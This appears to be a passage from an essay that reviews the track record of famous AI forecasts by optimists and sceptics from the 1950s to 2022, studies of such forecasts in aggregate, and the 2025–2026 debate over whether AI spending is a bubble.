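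Langlois thinks this part of the essay held up remarkably well, since the work of eyes, hands and legs did turn out to be harder to automate than calculation. But Simon judged his own record leniently. He said in a 1994 interview that all his predictions had come true except the one about chess, which was off by only a factor of four. Deep Blue's victory three years later showed that he was exactly right about the factor of four, but the 1960 forecast had already failed nine years before the interview.

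An even more famous forecast may have been fabricated. In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach wrote in Life magazine that Marvin Minsky expected "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. The machine would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. Darrach added that other researchers thought this too optimistic and said they would need 15 years.

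Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed old AI forecasts for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, found good reasons to distrust Darrach's article. Minsky denied the quotation and wrote a long rebuttal. Bertram Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach at SRI, said many of the article's quotations were imaginary or out of context. Darrach also misspelled the name of the robot Shakey, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and claimed Shakey could explore the moon for months without instructions, when it could barely get down a straight corridor.

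The forecast failed, but it is unfair to count it against Minsky, whose published words are enough to judge his predictions. In 1967 he wrote that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 30 years, he was wrong by 1997. In 1961 he had written only that machines "may surpass us" within our lifetime, which is too hedged to score as right or wrong.

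In 1959 the British mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1.5, which means between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he gave 1978 as the date when machines would take over the hardest scientific problems. By 1970 he expected a machine far more intelligent than any person in about 1994, give or take ten years, which was sixteen years later than his 1962 date.

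Promoters of neural networks have made the same kind of mistake. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton told a conference that people should "stop training radiologists now", because deep learning would obviously do better than them within five years. Six years later, according to Nautilus' *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), deep learning had not replaced a single radiologist. Hinton had predicted only that it would read scans better, but his advice assumed that this would make radiologists unnecessary.

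### Sceptics

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked symbolic AI in a 1965 report, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, and in a 1972 book, *What Computers Can't Do*. He thought people rely on an understanding of their situation that they cannot fully state as rules. Someone getting a midnight snack from the refrigerator, for instance, ignores nearly everything that could logically happen on the way. A rule-based program needs either instructions about what to ignore or a way to determine it.

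Historians disagree about whether Dreyfus understood the field he attacked. Muehlhauser expected to side with the critics until he read Dreyfus's 1965 report, which he found largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) includes the report as one of its five case studies.

Dreyfus often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer". Muehlhauser argues that he meant a computer programmed with the symbolic methods of the time. If so, he was right, since expert systems later failed partly because nobody could write down enough of what experts know. But if he meant all computers, he was wrong about a great deal. Neural networks run on digital computers, and they now do many of the things he thought rules could not capture. They learn to do these things from examples, which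 fits his view that written rules would not be enough.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had a better record on neural networks than either side. In 1961 he suggested that tasks such as pattern recognition and translation might need a new type of computer, in which groups of parts worked together and no single part had a simple job. In 1963 he called neural networks an important line of research with "a long-range future", but he did not expect "too much in the way of spectacular results" for a decade or two unless there was a breakthrough in knowledge of the brain. The next twenty years went much as he expected. He was wrong mainly about the source of the breakthrough, which owed much more to calculus and computer chips than to neurophysiology.

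The next wave of scepticism came after neural networks had become successful. *AI winter is well on its way* (Piekniewski, 2018) compared predicting an AI winter to predicting a stock market crash, which is "almost certain" to happen but at a time nobody can name. The forecast can't be proven wrong because it has no deadline, but as of late 2026 no such winter has come.

His first reason was that deep learning did not scale. Image-recognition programs had stopped improving much once they used about 100 times AlexNet's compute, and he argued that more compute would help little without far more data, which in practice came only from simulated games. He overlooked ordinary text, which needs no labels and was available in enormous quantities. Two years later OpenAI used it to train GPT-3, which had about 2,900 times as many weights as AlexNet.

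He had a better case on self-driving cars, his other main example. Popular Science's *Another AI winter could usher in a dark period for artificial intelligence* lists what carmakers had promised. In 2015 Elon Musk of Tesla said a fully autonomous car would be on the road in 2018. General Motors was aiming for 2019 and Ford for 2021. All three missed their dates. Ford closed its self-driving venture in 2022, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in 2024. Other companies' driverless taxis, however, now carry passengers in several American cities.

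Piekniewski also counted tweets by Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, who posted 0.8 a day in 2016 but only 0.26 a day in early 2018. Piekniewski took the drop as a possible sign of fading confidence, but it is very weak evidence, since people tweet less for many reasons.

In *Is the next artificial intelligence winter coming?*, Fournier-Viger reported one forecast from that year that did have a date. A leading researcher he met at a conference thought an AI winter could begin within six months, because many companies saw no return on their AI projects. No winter began. *AI Winter Sets In*, published at about the same time by Ng's education company, took the opposite view. It acknowledged that Google's parent company had spent heavily on DeepMind, but argued that AI was already earning significant revenue. The article was right, although its publisher had an obvious interest in the answer.

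In March 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published an essay in Nautilus titled "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". In the text he claimed only that "we may already be running into scaling limits", which was more careful than the title. Marcus pointed out that the scaling curves measured how well a model predicts words, not whether it understands them. He also cited research in which larger models became more fluent but no more trustworthy. In one of his examples, GPT-3 was given a story about someone who adds a spoonful of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice, and it wrote that the drinker was now dead.

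Gary Marcus's 2022 article "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" was badly wrong as a forecast of slowing progress. ChatGPT appeared eight months later, and by 2026 AI systems were proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Marcus's point about measurement was sound, since nobody could have predicted these abilities from the scaling curves. He was also partly right to recommend hybrids of neural networks and symbolic methods, since symbolic programs now check proofs that neural networks have found.

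Marcus has since described the claim differently. In an interview with Communications of the ACM, he said the essay was about why scaling would not lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with abilities as broad as a person's. In *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*, he wrote that he would raise the same concerns again. The newer version of the claim is much harder to prove wrong, because it has no deadline and people disagree about what would count as AGI.

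The table applies the same rules to both sides.

| Forecast | Deadline | Result by late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simon, 1957: a computer is chess champion | 1967 | Missed by 30 years |
| Simon, 1960: machines can do every job in an organization | 1985 | Missed, and still not true |
| Minsky, 1967: AI is substantially solved | About 1997 | Missed |
| Life, 1970: a machine of average human intelligence | 1978 | Missed, but Minsky denied saying it |
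| Hinton, 2016: deep learning outdoes radiologists | 2021 | Missed |
| Shannon, 1963: little that is spectacular from neural networks | 1973 to 1983 | Correct |
| Dreyfus, 1965: rules cannot reproduce human understanding | None | Largely correct about symbolic programs, not about computers in general |
| Piekniewski, 2018: an AI winter is coming | None | No winter so far |
| Unnamed researcher, 2018: a winter could start within six months | 2019 | Did not happen, though "could" leaves a way out |
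| Marcus, 2022: deep learning is hitting a wall | None | Wrong about progress, right that the scaling curves measured too little |

The promoters named dates and missed them, while the sceptics' record looks better than it is because they mostly avoided dates. These forecasts are a poor sample of what experts believed, because all of them are famous and people tend to remember extreme forecasts.

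In a 1972 survey, the Edinburgh researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human. Only 27% expected this within 20 years, while 32% said 20 to 50 years and 42% said more than 50. Nearly three quarters of them therefore avoided the overoptimism that histories of AI usually attribute to the whole field.

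### Studies of many forecasts at once

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tried to assess AI forecasts systematically. Researchers at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with advanced AI, had searched the literature since 1950 and collected 257 predictions. Armstrong took the 95 that indicated when human-level AI would arrive and reduced each to a single year. He used the midpoint if a forecaster gave a range, and the stated year if a forecaster gave one with a 50% chance.

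The predicted dates for AI were spread so widely that most had to be wrong, and gaps of fifty years between experts were common. The most popular answer was 16 to 25 years away, given in 21 of 62 expert predictions and 13 of 33 non-expert predictions. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the joke that experts predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths, in time to save them. They found it was false, as only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

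Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted result was that experts did no better than amateurs, or at least gave the same answers. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that this came from a spreadsheet mistake, and the two men agreed. The column they had used to identify experts recorded how someone had reached a prediction, so they counted experts who gave an argument, rather than relying on intuition, as non-experts. Five people, including Good, were in both groups.

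Armstrong then sorted the forecasters by what they did for a living.

| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

People trying to build a general machine were twice as likely as other AI researchers to expect one within 10 to 25 years. They may know more about the subject, or they may have chosen the work because they were already optimistic. The numbers are small, and a table of expectations isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

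Armstrong and Sotala also argued that the newer predictions resembled 15 that had already failed. This argument is weaker than it seems, because a prediction could have failed by 2012 only if its date had passed. The failed predictions therefore had to have fairly short horizons, and a 1990 forecast of AI in 50 years could not be among them.

Their explanation for the poor forecasts has held up better. Experts learn to judge well when they get quick feedback on repeated tasks, and people predicting a machine that has never existed get no such feedback. They also distinguished progress by "grind", which people can estimate fairly well, from progress that needs a new insight, such as solving the Riemann hypothesis. They doubted that it would be solved soon, since it had resisted proof for so long, but warned that any such estimate needed very wide error bars.

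For his 2016 review, Muehlhauser read or skimmed several histories of AI and looked up the original sources of many predictions to see what people had meant. He concluded that expectations of human-level AI peaked between 1956 and about 1973, and that most experts then became cautious. The boom of the early 1980s was about narrow commercial products. For 1971 to 1992, the collection he examined contained only three individual forecasts of human-level AI.

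This undermines the idea that AI researchers make the same promise every twenty years. But it is one man's reading of the histories, which he presented as impressions. He also warned that the forecasts were a biased sample. About 70% of the 65 individual predictions came from the first AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, or one blogger's interviews in 2011 and 2012. The collection came from the same institute that had supplied Armstrong and Sotala, so the two studies share much of their evidence.

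Muehlhauser's review *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) found that old long-range forecasts were often too vague to score. Newer exercises try to fix this by asking for probabilities on precise questions. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) describes 111 questions about AI commissioned in 2019, 69 of which had answers by June 2023. Levermore (2023) checked a 2016 survey in which AI researchers had estimated when machines would reach various milestones. Text generation and coding had progressed faster than the researchers expected, and game playing and robotics more slowly. He still thought they had been reasonably good at predicting which areas would progress fastest.

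### Why one famous recovery proves so little

The perceptron is a single case, so we can't use it to estimate how often disappointing methods recover. Without that estimate, we can't conclude from its history that such methods deserve patience.

Suppose that 100 methods attract great hopes and then disappoint, and that 10 of them recover decades later. Historians write about all 10, because they led to important later methods, but about only 5 of the other 90. Someone who reads all 15 histories will find that two thirds of the methods recovered, when the true rate is 10%. We know about the perceptron in such detail because neural networks succeeded, so its history shows that recovery is possible, but not how common it is.

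Historians can make this worse by leaving out the dead ends. Olazaran cites the philosopher Thomas Kuhn, who argued that scientists rewrite their textbooks after each revolution so that earlier work seems to lead naturally to the present view. A history written this way makes Rosenblatt's layers of weights look like an early version of deep learning and omits his random wiring, which led nowhere.

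Expert systems had a similar boom and slump. In the late 1980s they had a much better commercial record than neural networks, which had produced little more than demonstrations. The chemical company DuPont alone had 100 expert systems in use and 500 in development, and they were saving it an estimated $10 million a year. An investor judging by results would have chosen expert systems, but their rules proved too expensive to maintain. Nearly forty years later, rule-based programs still do useful work, but expert systems have not returned as the leading method of AI.

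In 1984 Fortune magazine reported that Minsky and another AI researcher, Roger Schank, thought expert systems were mostly 20-year-old techniques that cheaper computers had made practical. They meant this as a criticism, and later events supported them. But the description also fits AlexNet in 2012. The important difference was whether the old technique would keep improving as computers got even cheaper, and a slump in funding doesn't show whether it will.

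Whether a field has recovered also depends on whether we judge its goal or its methods. Automatic translation recovered completely from the ALPAC report of 1966, but the hand-written grammar rules that ALPAC had criticized did not. Similarly, some of what Simon forecast has now happened, but mostly through neural networks, the rival of the approach he was promoting.

### Is there a hype cycle?

Since 1995 the consulting firm Gartner has promoted a curve called the hype cycle, in which expectations for a new technology rise to a peak, fall into a "trough of disillusionment", and then climb to a plateau of steady use. Neural networks fit this pattern except that expectations for them fell twice.

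Most technologies do not follow Gartner's hype cycle. The venture capitalist Michael Mullany went through Gartner's annual charts of emerging technologies from 2000 to 2016, which covered more than 200 technologies. He found that only a handful had moved along the whole curve roughly as predicted, and that more than 50 had appeared in only one year. In 2024 The Economist estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go through the whole cycle, and that six in ten of those that fall into the "trough of disillusionment" never come out.

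Both results are imprecise. Gartner's charts record its analysts' placement of each technology rather than measured public expectations, and the firm can drop or rename an entry. The Economist's figures depend on what counts as a breakthrough and how long we wait for one. A count made in 1975 would have listed neural networks among the failures. Still, both attempts start from a list of technologies instead of a list of successes, which is the right way to look for a pattern. They suggest that a slump doesn't mean a technology will fail or that it will eventually succeed.

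### Whether a method works, scales and pays

Enthusiasts and critics of a method often argue about different things because hype combines three questions: whether the method works on a test, whether it keeps improving with more data and compute, and whether it is worth more than it costs. A 1982 Fortune article that Muehlhauser quotes warned of one way of confusing them, the "first-step fallacy", in which people see a simple program succeed and conclude that a truly intelligent machine will follow.

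The Mark I passed a few narrow tests, but its builders had no way to make it much better. Expert systems also did well on tests and were very profitable for a few companies, but they did not scale. The check readers of the 1990s worked and were profitable at one job. Today's models do very well on tests, and so far their performance has kept rising with better methods and more compute. The dispute in 2025 and 2026 has mainly been about whether they pay off financially.

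Software is the best place to look, because programmers took up AI early and their work leaves records. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's September 2026 account, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*

The extra code may still be useful despite such a gap. Suppose writing code takes 36% of the work on a release, and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast while design, testing and approval take as long as before. The total work falls from 100 units to 64 + 36/2.8, or about 77, so a team can produce about 30% more releases. On this view, the gains will grow as companies speed up the other steps. A less hopeful reading is that programmers now write code that few people wanted. The download figures suggest this, though people have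 limited time to try new programs, and a better version of an old one may not attract more downloads.

The sums are much larger for the companies that build the models. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue had reached $17 billion, about twelve times as much as a year earlier. The securities filing with that figure also disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, which equals about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate.

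People who see a bubble point to this mismatch. Anthropic's growth slowed from about 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, and its operating profit turned into an operating loss of $567 million. The commitments remain even if customers stop coming. The Bank of England had already warned in October 2025 that AI companies' share prices looked stretched and could fall sharply. The critics add that chips, unlike railways or telephone cables, become outdated within years, so unused capacity will not keep its value for long.

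The other side replies that the revenue is real and still growing fast. If Anthropic's sales rose by 47% a quarter for another year, the same commitments would equal less than three years of revenue. The company mainly blamed its loss on expensive short-term computing contracts, which suggests it lacked computing capacity, not customers. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, whose company sells the chips, rejected talk of a bubble in November 2025. That autumn, Jeff Bezos of Amazon described a kind of industrial bubble, in which investors might lose money while society kept the inventions.

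Both sides are extrapolating. Revenue cannot keep growing 47% a quarter for many years, because it would multiply nearly fivefold every year. The figure of 13 years of revenue is equally misleading, because the company's sales have just grown twelvefold.

A bubble also differs from an AI winter. American technology shares lost more than three quarters of their value between 2000 and 2002, while the number of people using the internet kept rising. A crash in AI shares would show that investors had paid too much, not that the models had stopped working. It could still slow the technology down, because neural networks have improved partly through companies being able to afford ever more compute. If the models do not make enough money, companies may never find out how much more the models would have improved with more compute.
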